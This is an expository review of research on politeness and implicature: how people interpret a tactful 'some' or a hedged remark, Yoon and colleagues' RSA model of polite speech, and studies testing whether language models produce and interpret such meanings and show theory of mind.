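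| | "Some people loved it" | "Some people hated it" |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnefon and colleagues, 2009 | 17% | 42% |
| Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney, 2011 | 27% | 55% |
| Mazzarella and colleagues, first study | 32% | 45% |
| Mazzarella and colleagues, second study | 12.5% | 45% |

The effect therefore holds up well. The last two rows also separate the two reasons for not using a stronger word. When the story made it clear that Denise knew everyone's opinion, far fewer people thought that "some loved it" might mean all, which suggests that many in the first study had wondered how much she knew. The figure for "hated" did not change, so doubts about her knowledge don't seem to have mattered much there, as we would expect if people were doubting her frankness. The two studies differed in more than Denise's knowledge, so this comparison is only suggestive.

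Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney found that people who accepted "everybody hated it" took longer, and inferred that politeness makes "some" harder to interpret. But they had shown the sentence and the question together, so the delay could have come from either. When Mazzarella and colleagues put them on separate screens, the time people spent reading "Some people hated your speech" did not depend on how they later answered. The delay came at the question. In the second study, people who read "hated" took 5.6 seconds to say yes and 4.6 to say no, while the two answers took about equally long after "loved".

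This fits the view that people first understand "not all" and then weigh whether to trust it, but the evidence is thin. When the researchers compared average times, the interaction between wording and answer was not significant in either study (p = 0.06 and 0.08). It was significant in the second study only in a separate analysis that used the times to predict the answers. Finding no difference in reading times is also weak evidence that there is none. The ratings from Denise's listeners may be better evidence, because people called her dishonest for saying "some" when she knew "all". It is hard to see why they would if "some" had conveyed only "at least some", which was true.

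The question put to a language model matters, because "What did she want you to think?" and "Is it possible that everybody hated it?" can have different right answers after the same sentence.

### A speaker with three aims

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extended the RSA model to cover tact. In their running example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows about poetry, how it was. Ann privately rates it from zero to three hearts. She can say that it was, or wasn't, "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing", which makes eight possible answers.

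The model starts with a simpler speaker, who has only two aims, to be informative and to be kind. Bob knows that Ann may have these aims but not how much weight she gives each, so he has to infer the weights along with the quality of his poem. "Terrible" is easy to interpret because nobody says it out of kindness, but a speaker who only wanted to please him would call any poem "amazing". Bob therefore learns less from praise than from criticism.

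The full model gives Ann a third aim, to influence what Bob concludes about her. She scores each possible utterance u as follows:

U(u) = ω₁ · log L₁(s | u) + ω₂ · E[V(s)] + ω₃ · log L₁(φ | u) − C(u)

- The first term is how informative the utterance is. L₁(s | u) is the probability that Bob gives to s, the number of hearts the poem really deserves, after hearing u.
- The second is kindness. V(s) is how much Bob would like to have earned s hearts, which Yoon and colleagues set equal to the number of hearts, and E is the average over what Bob now believes.
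- The third is how Ann comes across. φ is the balance between honesty and kindness that she wants Bob to see in her, and L₁(φ | u) is the probability he gives to it.
- C(u), the cost, is higher for the longer "wasn't" versions.

The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ set how much each aim counts. From people's choices, Yoon and colleagues estimated them at 0.36, 0.11 and 0.54 for speakers trying to be both informative and kind.

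To see why Ann might say "It wasn't terrible", suppose the poem deserves no hearts. The beliefs in this table are invented.

| Ann says | Bob's probability for no hearts | Hearts Bob expects | Bob's probability that Ann is trying to be both honest and kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 80% | 0.3 | 10% |
| "It wasn't terrible" | 15% | 1.4 | 50% |
| "It was amazing" | 5% | 2.4 | 15% |

Putting these into the formula with the estimated weights, and ignoring the small cost of the extra word, gives the following scores.

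| Ann says | Informative | Kind | Appearing to be both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | −0.08 | 0.03 | −1.24 | −1.29 |
| "It wasn't terrible" | −0.68 | 0.15 | −0.37 | −0.90 |
| "It was amazing" | −1.08 | 0.26 | −1.02 | −1.84 |

If only the first two terms counted, the blunt answer would score higher, because "It wasn't terrible" gives Bob little information and makes the poem sound better than it is. The hedged answer scores higher on the third term because neither a brutally honest speaker nor a flatterer would be likely to choose it. Ann can't be both truthful and kind about a poem this bad, so she shows Bob that she cares about both.

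Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 Americans, who each answered twelve questions about what Ann would say. The questions paired each of the four ratings with each of three goals: giving accurate feedback, making Bob feel good, or both. As predicted, people used "wasn't" most for bad performances when the speaker had both goals. The model's predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in their choices.

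That figure is less impressive than it looks, because people almost never chose some of the answers and any sensible model will get those right. The model still reached 96% without the kindness term and 92% without the self-presentation term. Better evidence comes from a comparison that penalizes models for flexibility, in which the data favored the full model over its nearest rival by a factor of more than 50,000. Only the full model reproduced people's strong preference for "wasn't terrible" and "wasn't bad" when the poem deserved no hearts.

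The weights are harder to interpret because the self-presentation term had the largest weight, 0.62, even when the speaker's only goal was to be informative. Perhaps people care that much about how they come across, or perhaps the term captures other reasons for choosing a phrase. The model also includes a listener who infers politeness, but the experiment tested only what speakers would say, and no participants took the listener's role.

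### Language models that write politely

Participants in Yoon and colleagues' task choose a reply, so researchers can give the task to a language model unchanged. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Murthy and colleagues collected language models' replies in a polite-speech task and fitted Yoon's formula to them. Each model gets its own weights for being informative, being kind and appearing to be both, so researchers can compare models with each other and with people.

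The weights summarise a pattern of choices, but they don't show that the program weighs three aims, just as a good fit to people's answers doesn't show that Ann does logarithms in her head. Yoon's results are another reason for caution. If a version with no kindness term fits people nearly as well as the full one, somewhat different sets of weights may describe the same replies almost equally well.

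Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave eleven models the original task and compared how often models and people chose each reply. The rank correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.73 for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 70B, 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.11 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model with the smallest errors in matching people's choices, preferred "wasn't terrible" for the worst performances, as people do, when the goal was to be both honest and kind.

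A model usually gave the same reply every time, while people's choices were spread over several. Models also sometimes kept softening their replies when the goal was only to inform and people would have said "was bad". When Zhao and Hawkins gave no goal, GPT-4o's replies were almost identical to those it gave when asked to be informative (a correlation of 0.99), while most of the other models' replies were closest to those they gave when asked to pursue both goals. A model's default tact therefore varies with how its developers trained it.

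People choosing from only eight replies can't give a specific compliment, such as praise for a poem's second stanza. Zhao and Hawkins therefore had 156 people, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B write their own replies to the same scenarios. Another 156 people preferred the model's reply to the human one 66% of the time. Given two replies by the same writer, they also correctly picked the one written for a given goal 75% of the time when the writer was a model and 66% when it was a person.

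Zhao and Hawkins found, however, that the models relied heavily on negative politeness, such as hedges and indirectness, even when the news was good and people built rapport instead. A person might praise the listener's creativity and suggest building on it, while a model would say it was "somewhat concerned" that the approach might not be optimal. The judges didn't notice this as a fault, since they preferred the models' replies.

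The free replies also suggest that Yoon's result has limited scope. Of 1,248 replies, 527 used a simple evaluation such as "it was good", and only 35 of those used a negation such as "wasn't terrible". When people can say anything, they seem to be tactful in other ways.

Zhao (2026), in a master's thesis that reports the same study, points out that a reader may not know whether a model's hedge reflects a poor opinion of the work or just the model's habits. The listeners in Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment suggest that a reader who takes "somewhat concerned" as tact will assume the real verdict is worse. If the model hedges about everything, that assumption will be wrong. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may have different habits.

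### Language models that read politeness

Writing a tactful reply and recognising one are different abilities. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, note that researchers test models both as writers and as judges of language but rarely compare the two roles directly. Sieker and Zarrieß compare models' pragmatic ability in both roles and report asymmetries. Zhao and Hawkins's results therefore don't show whether a model can recognise when someone else says "possibly" out of tact.

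The closest evidence on interpretation concerns indirect remarks in general. In *Expectations in implicatures*, Ginige Batlle and Rohde gave short dialogues to 35 people and to ChatGPT 5.2, which they ran 59 times. In one dialogue, Sofia asks either "Is John's haircut any good?" or "Anything new with John?", and Ethan replies that it looks as if someone went at John's head with electric-powered cutting implements. Participants judged whether Ethan could mean that the haircut looks bad. Other dialogues tested scalar implicatures. In one, Manu calls Toby's house "small" after a question that either did or did not mention "tiny", and participants judged whether Manu could mean that it is tiny.

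Both people and ChatGPT drew more inferences when the question brought the relevant contrast to mind. The question affected people's interpretations of both kinds of remark to a similar degree, but it affected ChatGPT's interpretations of roundabout remarks like Ethan's much more than those of scalar words, which stayed fairly stable. Ginige Batlle and Rohde think that ChatGPT relies on surface cues and needs explicit context when those cues are missing. That is plausible, but the 59 runs came from a single model and show little about others.

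They cite a 2026 preprint by Kohler and Gotzner, *Polarity asymmetries in large language models*, as converging evidence. It compares how people and GPT interpret indirect language, focusing on negative strengthening. People often take "not interesting" to mean "uninteresting", but are less inclined to take "not uninteresting" to mean "interesting". Hénot-Mortier's *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* had tested earlier language models for the same asymmetry.

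The traditional explanation for negative strengthening is politeness. Calling somebody's talk uninteresting is rude, so speakers say "not interesting" instead, and listeners know it. But Mazzarella and Gotzner, in *The polarity asymmetry of negative strengthening*, separated how hurtful a description was from whether its adjective was positive or negative, and in their two experiments the asymmetry depended on the adjective. Later experiments found that both matter. A model could therefore reproduce the human pattern by having learned how writers use "not" with positive adjectives, and a model that failed to reproduce it might still recognise tact elsewhere, so negative strengthening provides little evidence about whether a model considers the listener's feelings.

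Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Bonnefon experiments on language models, either the one with the doctor's "possibly" or the one with "some people hated your poem". They would be easy to run, and the human results are clear enough to compare with. A model that had only learned that "some" goes with "not all" would answer the same way for "loved" and "hated". A model that treated all bad news as probably worse than stated would answer the same way about your chili and a restaurant's.

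Anyone who tries this with a chatbot will have to change how the original stories address the reader. They begin "Imagine that you have joined a poetry club", which works for people. But if a user tells a chatbot that some people hated their poem and asks whether everybody did, a "yes" would be bad news for the user. A model that understood the hint might still reply "probably not" because its training encourages politeness. The experiment would then measure what the model is willing to say. Asking about a third person who will never see the answer would come closer to measuring what the model inferred.

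## What would show that a model infers as a listener does

The missing politeness experiments would show whether models interpret a tactful "some" as people do, but not how they arrive at the interpretation. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate the difference with multiplication. We can ask whether a model gives the same products as people, or whether it has learned the method people use to calculate them. A model that looks up every answer in a table would give the same products without having learned the method.

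Much of the interest in models as listeners depends on getting from matching answers to a matching method. The argument has three premises:

1. People reach these interpretations by reasoning about the speaker.
2. Models give the same interpretations, and change them when people do.
3. The best explanation is that models reason about the speaker too.

The reasoning need not be conscious, in people or in models. Each premise could be false independently of the others. If the first is false, for instance, a model could reason about the speaker and match people's answers perfectly without doing what people do.

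### Do people reason about the speaker?

Somebody who has heard "some" thousands of times may go straight to "not all" without thinking about the speaker. Hu and colleagues list three accounts of how people infer others' mental states. People may use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause behavior to infer the cause from the behavior. They may imagine what would lead them to act that way themselves. Or they may link visible features directly to mental states. A listener who hears "about $500" could use any of these methods to conclude that Jamie doesn't know the price.

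Some of the earlier evidence counts against a fixed link between word and conclusion. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants interpreted "one" differently depending on how many letters Laura had opened, and saying "about $500" hurt Jamie more with the insurance agent than with the friend. But ratings of pedantry looked more like habit. People probably reach some conclusions by habit and work out others, just as most adults remember that seven eights are 56 but have to work out 17 times 24.

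The first premise is therefore easier to defend if it claims only that people can reason about the speaker, and do so at least when the situation is unusual. This is why we learn more about a listener from Laura's phone call after she opens one letter than from "Some boys play."

Lombardi and Lenci (2026) raise a different objection in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, which is that many studies compare models with a single "correct" interpretation, although people's interpretations vary a great deal. They wrote their own examples of eight types of implicature by hand. Their earlier talk, *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models* (2025), describes 708 items and three ways of scoring the models: multiple choice, probabilities and open-ended answers.

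A test with a single correct answer can hide other reasonable interpretations, as an example in *Understanding Conversational Implicatures in Humans and LLMs* (Kang, 2026) shows. Alex says, "Carolyn had the ability to paint the board." Participants had to choose whether this meant that Carolyn could have painted the board but didn't, or that she could and did. Kang points out that a reasonable listener might think Alex left open whether she painted it, but participants couldn't choose that answer.

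But disagreement doesn't refute the first premise. In Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment, people disagreed about how likely the doctor thought deafness was, largely because they disagreed about whether the doctor was being tactful. Listeners who reason about a speaker's motives will reach different conclusions if they guess different motives.

Disagreement among people does change the standard for models. When 42% of people think it possible that everybody hated the poem, there is no single human answer to match. A model that always says "no" matches the majority but misses the result that most interested the experimenters, which is that far more people say "yes" about criticism than about praise. It makes more sense to ask whether a model's answers shift when people's do.

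### Do models give the same interpretations?

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Jennifer Hu, Sammy Floyd and others, 2023) tested people and models on seven kinds of indirect or implied meaning, including irony, metaphor and polite lies. The models of the time did worst on remarks that break social expectations, such as jokes and irony.

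That gap narrowed quickly. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave newer models 520 of the questions. With an outline of a theory of pragmatics in its prompt, GPT-4o scored higher overall than people had and matched them on irony. Some of its remaining errors may be due to flawed questions. In one, a pupil has done badly in an entrance exam and a teacher says, "This one is really sharp." This is sarcasm according to the answer key, but the teacher could mean that the pupil is clever despite the result.

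High scores no longer distinguish models from people very well, so comparing their errors is more useful. Kang gave 20 people and two small models the same 36 questions. People got about 33 right on average, GPT-4o-mini got 31 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 29. Kang found no significant difference in accuracy, though 36 questions are too few to detect a small one.

People did worst on roundabout descriptions of causes, such as "The intruders were the reason behind the passing of the victims," while the models did worst on sentences like the one about Carolyn. Both models got every question about "some" and about numbers right. Gemini missed a third of the implied meanings and none of the literal ones.

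Kang also tested two older models, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa, by comparing the probabilities they gave to the two interpretations. They got 16 and 20 questions right, about what guessing would produce. Kang attributes the low scores to the method, but since each method was used on different models, the age and size of the models could explain the gap equally well.

### One rule for every "if"

Conditional sentences show more clearly how a model can match people for the wrong reason. If somebody says, "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50," most listeners infer that they won't get the money unless they mow, though this doesn't follow logically from the sentence. But "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" doesn't suggest that there's no pizza if you aren't hungry. The listener can tell the two apart by asking why the speaker mentioned the condition. Mowing the lawn earns the money, while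 being hungry is the reason the information about the pizza might be useful.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models and 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical questions, the condition was false. In one, Mary had said "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50," nobody mowed the lawn, and participants judged whether Paul got €50. The expected answer is "no" to this question and "yes" to another about pizza.

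| | Expected answer about sentences like the lawn | Expected answer about sentences like the pizza |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |

Most of the models followed one of two rules. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to the logical meaning of "if" and drew neither inference. Eight, including Llama 3.3 70B, interpreted every "if" as "only if". Whether a model was open or closed, and whether its developers had trained it to reason, made no significant difference.

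The logical group's answers are partly defensible. Mary doesn't say whether Paul got €50 for some other reason, so a careful reader could decline to answer "no", but that didn't count as the expected answer. The pizza question is also slightly odd, because Mary says "If John is hungry" without offering John anything, and people didn't give the expected answer 43% of the time either.

The "only if" reading is harder to defend for the pizza sentence, because being hungry doesn't affect whether there is pizza in the oven. A test with only lawn sentences would have made Llama look more human than the average person. A model that always follows one rule will match people wherever the rule gives the human answer, so a test has to include pairs of cases in which the rule and a listener's reasoning lead to different answers.

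Morosi and colleagues explain the results by a bias towards literal meaning, which they attribute to models learning language without experience of the world. This explanation fits the logical group but not the eight models that went beyond the literal meaning even when they shouldn't have.

It is unlikely that individual people also follow a single rule and the averages hide it. If each person answered each type of sentence consistently, at least 45% of people gave the expected answer to both types (88% plus 57%, minus 100%), so they must have interpreted "if" in two different ways.

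### Changing one's mind

Premise two also requires models to revise an interpretation when people would. In Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' tests, models usually lowered the probability of an implicature after the speaker cancelled it. A stricter measure counts an item only if the person or model inferred the implicature at first and became less sure of it after the cancellation. On implicatures from real telephone calls, people did both on 72% of items, and the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning turned on, did so on 40%. On short invented dialogues, the figures were 90% and 76%.

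In real conversation, models mostly have trouble recognising the implicature, before it is cancelled. For example, a caller who says, "We're close to the golf course," implies that they play golf near home. People recognised 78% of such implicatures. Llama 3.3 70B recognised 60%, and the other leading models did worse than chance. The comparison slightly favours people, who passed if their average rating was above the middle of their own range, while a model had to prefer "true" to "false".

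Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also replaced the cancelling remark with one that supported the implicature or had nothing to do with it. GPT-5.4 kept its answer 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but responded correctly to supporting and cancelling remarks only 32% of the time. They conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them.

However, the measures favor that conclusion. A model counts as keeping a belief if it prefers the same answer as before, but it counts as changing one only if its probability moves. For GPT-5.4, the researchers estimated the probability from ten answers. If all ten were already "false", a cancelling remark could not lower the estimate further. A model that answered "false" to everything would score 100% for keeping beliefs and 0% for changing them. The leading models had missed many of these implicatures to begin with.

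Some failures may come from trouble with negation, a more basic problem than misunderstanding what a speaker implied. When the researchers replaced the natural cancellations with explicit ones, such as "to be clear, I'm not saying that you could help", models did better but in most cases still scored below 100%.

### Good listeners and good speakers

In the RSA model, the listener works out what an utterance means by considering what a speaker would have said in each situation. A language model that interpreted people this way would need a fairly good idea of how to speak. If it could recognise the right thing to say but not produce it, that would be some evidence against the third premise.

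Sieker and Zarrieß gave 14 models three parallel tasks as speakers and as judges. The first used questions that rest on a false assumption, such as how old the present king of France is. As speakers, the models should point out the mistake, and as judges, they should notice whether another answer did. The second task was to choose between words such as "the" and "a", where "a sun" would wrongly suggest that there are several. The third was a logic puzzle. None of the tasks tested implicature directly.

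Many models were better at judging language than at using it. Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate at judging articles and similar words than at choosing them. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time and were 14 and 18 points less accurate as judges. Most models were no more likely, and often less likely, to choose the right word in sentences they had judged correctly than in sentences they had judged wrongly. GPT-4o was an exception when it answered questions with false assumptions. In one of the two datasets, it answered well in 97% of the cases it judged correctly and 3% of those it judged wrongly.

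This is weaker evidence against the third premise than it looks. People's ability to understand also differs from their ability to speak, and a study of more than 100,000 young children found that understanding usually comes first. The judges in the false-assumption task also had an advantage, because their prompt stated the false assumption, while the speakers had to notice it. Still, the results show that a model's success as a listener doesn't prove that it will speak appropriately.

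### Association or inference?

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes two abilities that could explain why a model passed every test above. Associative theory of mind is a learned link between cues and predictions. For example, a model may have learned that people who say "about" tend not to know the exact price, especially when an insurance agent is asking. Causal theory of mind treats mental states as causes of behavior, so a model with this ability would infer that Jamie says "about" because Jamie has forgotten the price.

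Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the mirror test, in which an animal that sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its forehead counts as recognising itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it sees a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, and we would learn nothing from its success about how people pass.

To learn whether models infer as listeners do, researchers have studied what improves the models' performance. In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions interpreted implicatures better than their base versions did. One explanation is that this training rewards models for giving users what they want, and so teaches them to consider what speakers mean. Another is that it simply teaches them to answer test questions.

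Later results make it harder to believe that such training gives models a general understanding of speakers. In Kou and colleagues' experiments, the training made OLMo-3 much less likely to infer "not all" from "some" and a Qwen model much more likely to do so. If it had taught both models to reason about speakers, they should have moved towards the same answer, so the opposite changes look more like adjustments to a habit.

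A skill that comes from training can still be reasoning. Children also learn about other minds, partly from conversations about what people want and think. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models may have learned something similar from novels, fairy tales and film scripts, and describes the role of later training as largely unclear. Hu and colleagues suggest training some models on text that includes words such as "know" and "believe" and others on text without them, then testing whether the second group is worse at reasoning about minds.

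### What happens when the prompt explains Grice

If a model can reason about speakers but doesn't, a reminder should help. Sato and colleagues put a short outline of Grice's theory in the prompt and told models to reason accordingly. Every model did better this way than when it answered directly or reasoned step by step without the theory. The gain over the better of those two methods ranged from 3.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 9.6 for Phi-4.

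They also ran unusually good controls. They told models to reason in line with graph theory, which is irrelevant to the task, and with two theories they had made up. One of these, "Distance Primacy Pragmatics", claims that an utterance's meaning depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are standing. None of the controls beat the full outlines of real theories. But when the prompt only named a theory, the distance theory often did better than the real ones, so any benefit from naming a theory probably isn't due to models recalling what Grice wrote.

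Sato and colleagues say that they haven't established why the outline works. It may simply be a reminder that people often mean something other than what they say. Sato and colleagues kept only the categories of question that depend on non-literal meaning, so a bias against the literal option would raise the score even if the model inferred nothing about the speaker. Adding questions to which the literal answer is correct would test this. If the outline only creates that bias, models given it would start to choose non-literal readings of plain remarks.

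*PILAPS* (2026), a benchmark in two languages, provides some support for nudging models to consider mental states. Prompts that did this improved four models in both languages, though the gains could be small. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 81% to 85% in one language and from 86% to 87% in the other. The prompts made Gemini 3.5 Flash worse. Overall, they reduced the share of errors in which a model took a remark literally. On the items written for the benchmark, however, models that avoided the literal meaning often chose a wrong implied meaning or one that didn't follow at all.

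### Building the reasoning in

Another approach is to write Grice's reasoning into a program and test whether the program behaves more like people than a language model alone does. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) did this in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, using a language model to supply the judgments at each step. In one example, somebody asks how Alex did in a talent show, and Betsy replies, "Alex sang a song."

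1. The language model judges which of Grice's maxims Betsy's reply breaks. It gives too little information, which breaks the maxim of quantity.
2. The program picks out the violation that is most likely to matter.
3. The language model proposes four things Betsy might have meant, given that violation.
4. The program matches each proposal to one of the answer options and chooses the most frequent. Here that should be "Alex's performance was dull."

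The researchers compared the program with a single pass, in which they asked the same language model once. They tested both on 120 new combinations of story and remark, which they also gave to 285 people, and on 20 stories from the 2023 test. To find out which steps mattered, they made versions of the program with plainer wording of the maxims, with no maxims, and with absurd assumptions such as "the answer is relevant to building a house".

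The table shows how much each version raised the odds of choosing the intended interpretation, averaged over three language models. I converted these figures from the published regression estimates.

| What the program checks before proposing interpretations | Odds compared with a single pass |
|---|---|
| Grice's maxims | 2.1 times |
| Plainer versions of the maxims | 1.8 times |
| Nothing | 1.8 times |
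| Absurd assumptions | 1.7 times |

The version that used Grice's maxims performed best, and it also predicted the spread of people's answers much better than a single pass did. But most of the improvement came from proposing several interpretations before choosing one. Checking whether Betsy's remark was relevant to building a house did almost as well as checking nothing.

The results also differed between language models, which the averages don't show. The program mostly helped the weaker two, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-4o, it fitted people's answers about as well as a single pass did. With Llama, the version with Grice's maxims fitted about as well as the version without them.

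Judging whether a remark breaks a maxim, the step that most resembles reasoning about the speaker, was the least reliable. GPT-3.5-turbo judged that nearly every remark broke nearly every maxim, while people found far fewer violations. But people rated the language model's interpretations about as natural as those the researchers had written. Tsvilodub and colleagues speculate that a good supply of possible meanings may be enough, without a long check of the maxims.

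This agrees with the experiment on exaggerated kettle prices, in which a worked example about usual prices helped models more than one about the buyer's goals. In both cases, finding a sensible meaning accounted for most of the models' success, and spelling out the speaker's reasons added little. A model that proposes what Betsy might have meant could still be taking her motives into account without listing them. But a correct interpretation is poor evidence of such reasoning, since a system can do almost as well without an explicit account of why Betsy spoke as she did.

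### Taking away the familiar words

One way to separate inference from learned association is to test models in situations where they have no association to recall. Hu and colleagues recommend benchmarks that test the same principle in a different situation. In one of their examples, a program sees characters save effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then has to predict that they will go through a hole in a wall instead of walking around it.

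Researchers could do the same with approximators. They could describe a made-up language in which "tor fifty" means any number from 45 to 55, and have a clerk use it to say how many parcels have arrived. A model might still treat "tor" as a translation of "about" and carry over what it has learned about that word. To prevent this, the researchers could vary how hard it is to say the exact number. Exact numbers could be short in one version and take a whole sentence in the other, so that in the second version even a clerk who has counted the parcels would normally say "tor fifty".

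A listener who reasons about the clerk should infer ignorance much more readily in the first version. The RSA model accounts for this difference with its cost term. A language model that relied on an association carried over from "about" would make the same inference in both versions.

A defender of association could reply that enough associations would cover cases like these too, since the training data contain many stories about people taking shortcuts. The disagreement is then partly about words. If a model's associations let it work out what a speaker of an unfamiliar language knows and predict what that speaker will do next, "real" inference may add little.

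### What this would show about theory of mind

The best-known tests of theory of mind concern beliefs that the participant knows to be false. In the classic test, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. To predict that Sally will look on the table, a child has to keep track of what Sally believes separately from where the sandwich is.

Some strong results support the view that models have this ability. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, and argued that either theory of mind had emerged in the models or the tests don't measure it. James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), one way to reconcile such results with models' failures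 is to accept that theory of mind takes different forms and that a system unlike us may show it differently.

Sceptics point out that models can fail when the tests change slightly. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Models correctly said that Sam would expect chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the models gave the same answer, although Sam could see the popcorn.

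This is less conclusive than it seems, because people also did worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as the models. A model might fail because it doesn't grasp what "transparent" implies, rather than because it can't represent Sam's beliefs. Conversely, newer models may now pass because developers have trained them on the published failures. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend using models that no longer change.

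Listening well can even lower a model's score. In one story, a hard drive contains audio files and "confusingly" has a label saying "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so the right answer is that she expects audio. But a reader who wonders why the writer called the label confusing may conclude that somebody in the story is about to be confused, and answer "video". That reader has reasoned about the writer's intentions, when the question called for reasoning about the boss's.

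Researchers also disagree about whether people need theory of mind to understand implied meanings. Hu and colleagues think models could help to settle this. If a model understood implied meanings well but failed tests of theory of mind, people might not strictly need theory of mind to understand them either. An early study by Chiara Barattieri di San Pietro and colleagues found a similar pattern in ChatGPT, whose pragmatic skills were mostly human-like except where they depended on representing what somebody was thinking.

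*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) sets out what to expect if theory of mind and pragmatics share resources inside a model. Models that do well on one should do well on the other, though this alone would be weak evidence because better models tend to be better at everything. A model's score on theory of mind should also predict its score on pragmatics better than its general command of language does, which would be stronger evidence.

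A listener who infers "not all" from "some" has therefore not shown much theory of mind. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites two criteria that François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed for a valid test of theory of mind. The task must require the participant to distinguish another person's mental state from their own knowledge, and it must rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations.

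Most of the experiments on approximate and hedged answers meet neither criterion. The dialogue about Jamie's bicycle, for example, doesn't say what the bicycle cost, so the model has no knowledge of its own to set aside. The trivia statements in Belem and colleagues' experiment meet the first criterion, and there the models' own knowledge influenced their estimates of what the speaker believed. The test using Laura's letters comes closest to meeting the second, but the only models known to have been tested on it in full are several years old.

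### Whether a model's answers fit together

A listener who really attributes a mental state to a speaker should use it for more than one purpose. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) tests this. If a model infers from a film-goer's choice that they like action movies, it should also predict that someone with the same beliefs who likes action movies would make that choice. The researchers ran this test because their earlier results could be explained by GPT-4o having many narrow theories, each of which agrees with people's judgments in its own domain but not with the other theories. They found little consistency between its predictions of what people would do and its inferences about what people think and want.

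The same approach would work for Jamie. After "The bicycle cost about $500", an experimenter could ask a model how likely Jamie is to know the exact price, how competent Jamie seems, and what Jamie will do if the agent insists on an exact figure. If the model judges that Jamie has forgotten the price, it should predict that Jamie will look for the receipt. If it rates Jamie as poorly informed but predicts that Jamie will immediately answer "$512", it is probably responding to the word "about" separately for each question. The GPT-3 model that Trott tested failed in a similar way. It could say what Laura knew but didn't use that when interpreting "some".

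Experimenters should also check what models do when nobody asks about the speaker's mind. People attribute intentions even to triangles moving on a screen, while models have often done so only when prompted. An experimenter could give a model Jamie's answer and ask it only to fill in the insurance claim. If the model entered "$500" as the purchase price, it would have lost what "about" conveyed, even if it could explain the word correctly when asked. A good claims assistant would mark the figure as an estimate and ask for a receipt.

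Looking inside the model would bear most directly on the third premise, and none of these tests does so. Mohsen Jamali and colleagues found that models' internal representations carry information about whether a character's belief is true or false. A model that interprets "some" by reasoning about the speaker should likewise represent internally how much Laura has seen. Researchers could look for this representation and then alter it, so that the model treated Laura as having opened one letter when in the text she had opened three. If the model then stopped inferring "not all", its interpretation would depend on what it took Laura to know. If nothing changed, the model would have the information but not use it for this inference. Hu and colleagues caution that such work still depends on deciding beforehand what counts as representing a belief, and suggest taking the variables to look for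 from models of human reasoning such as RSA.
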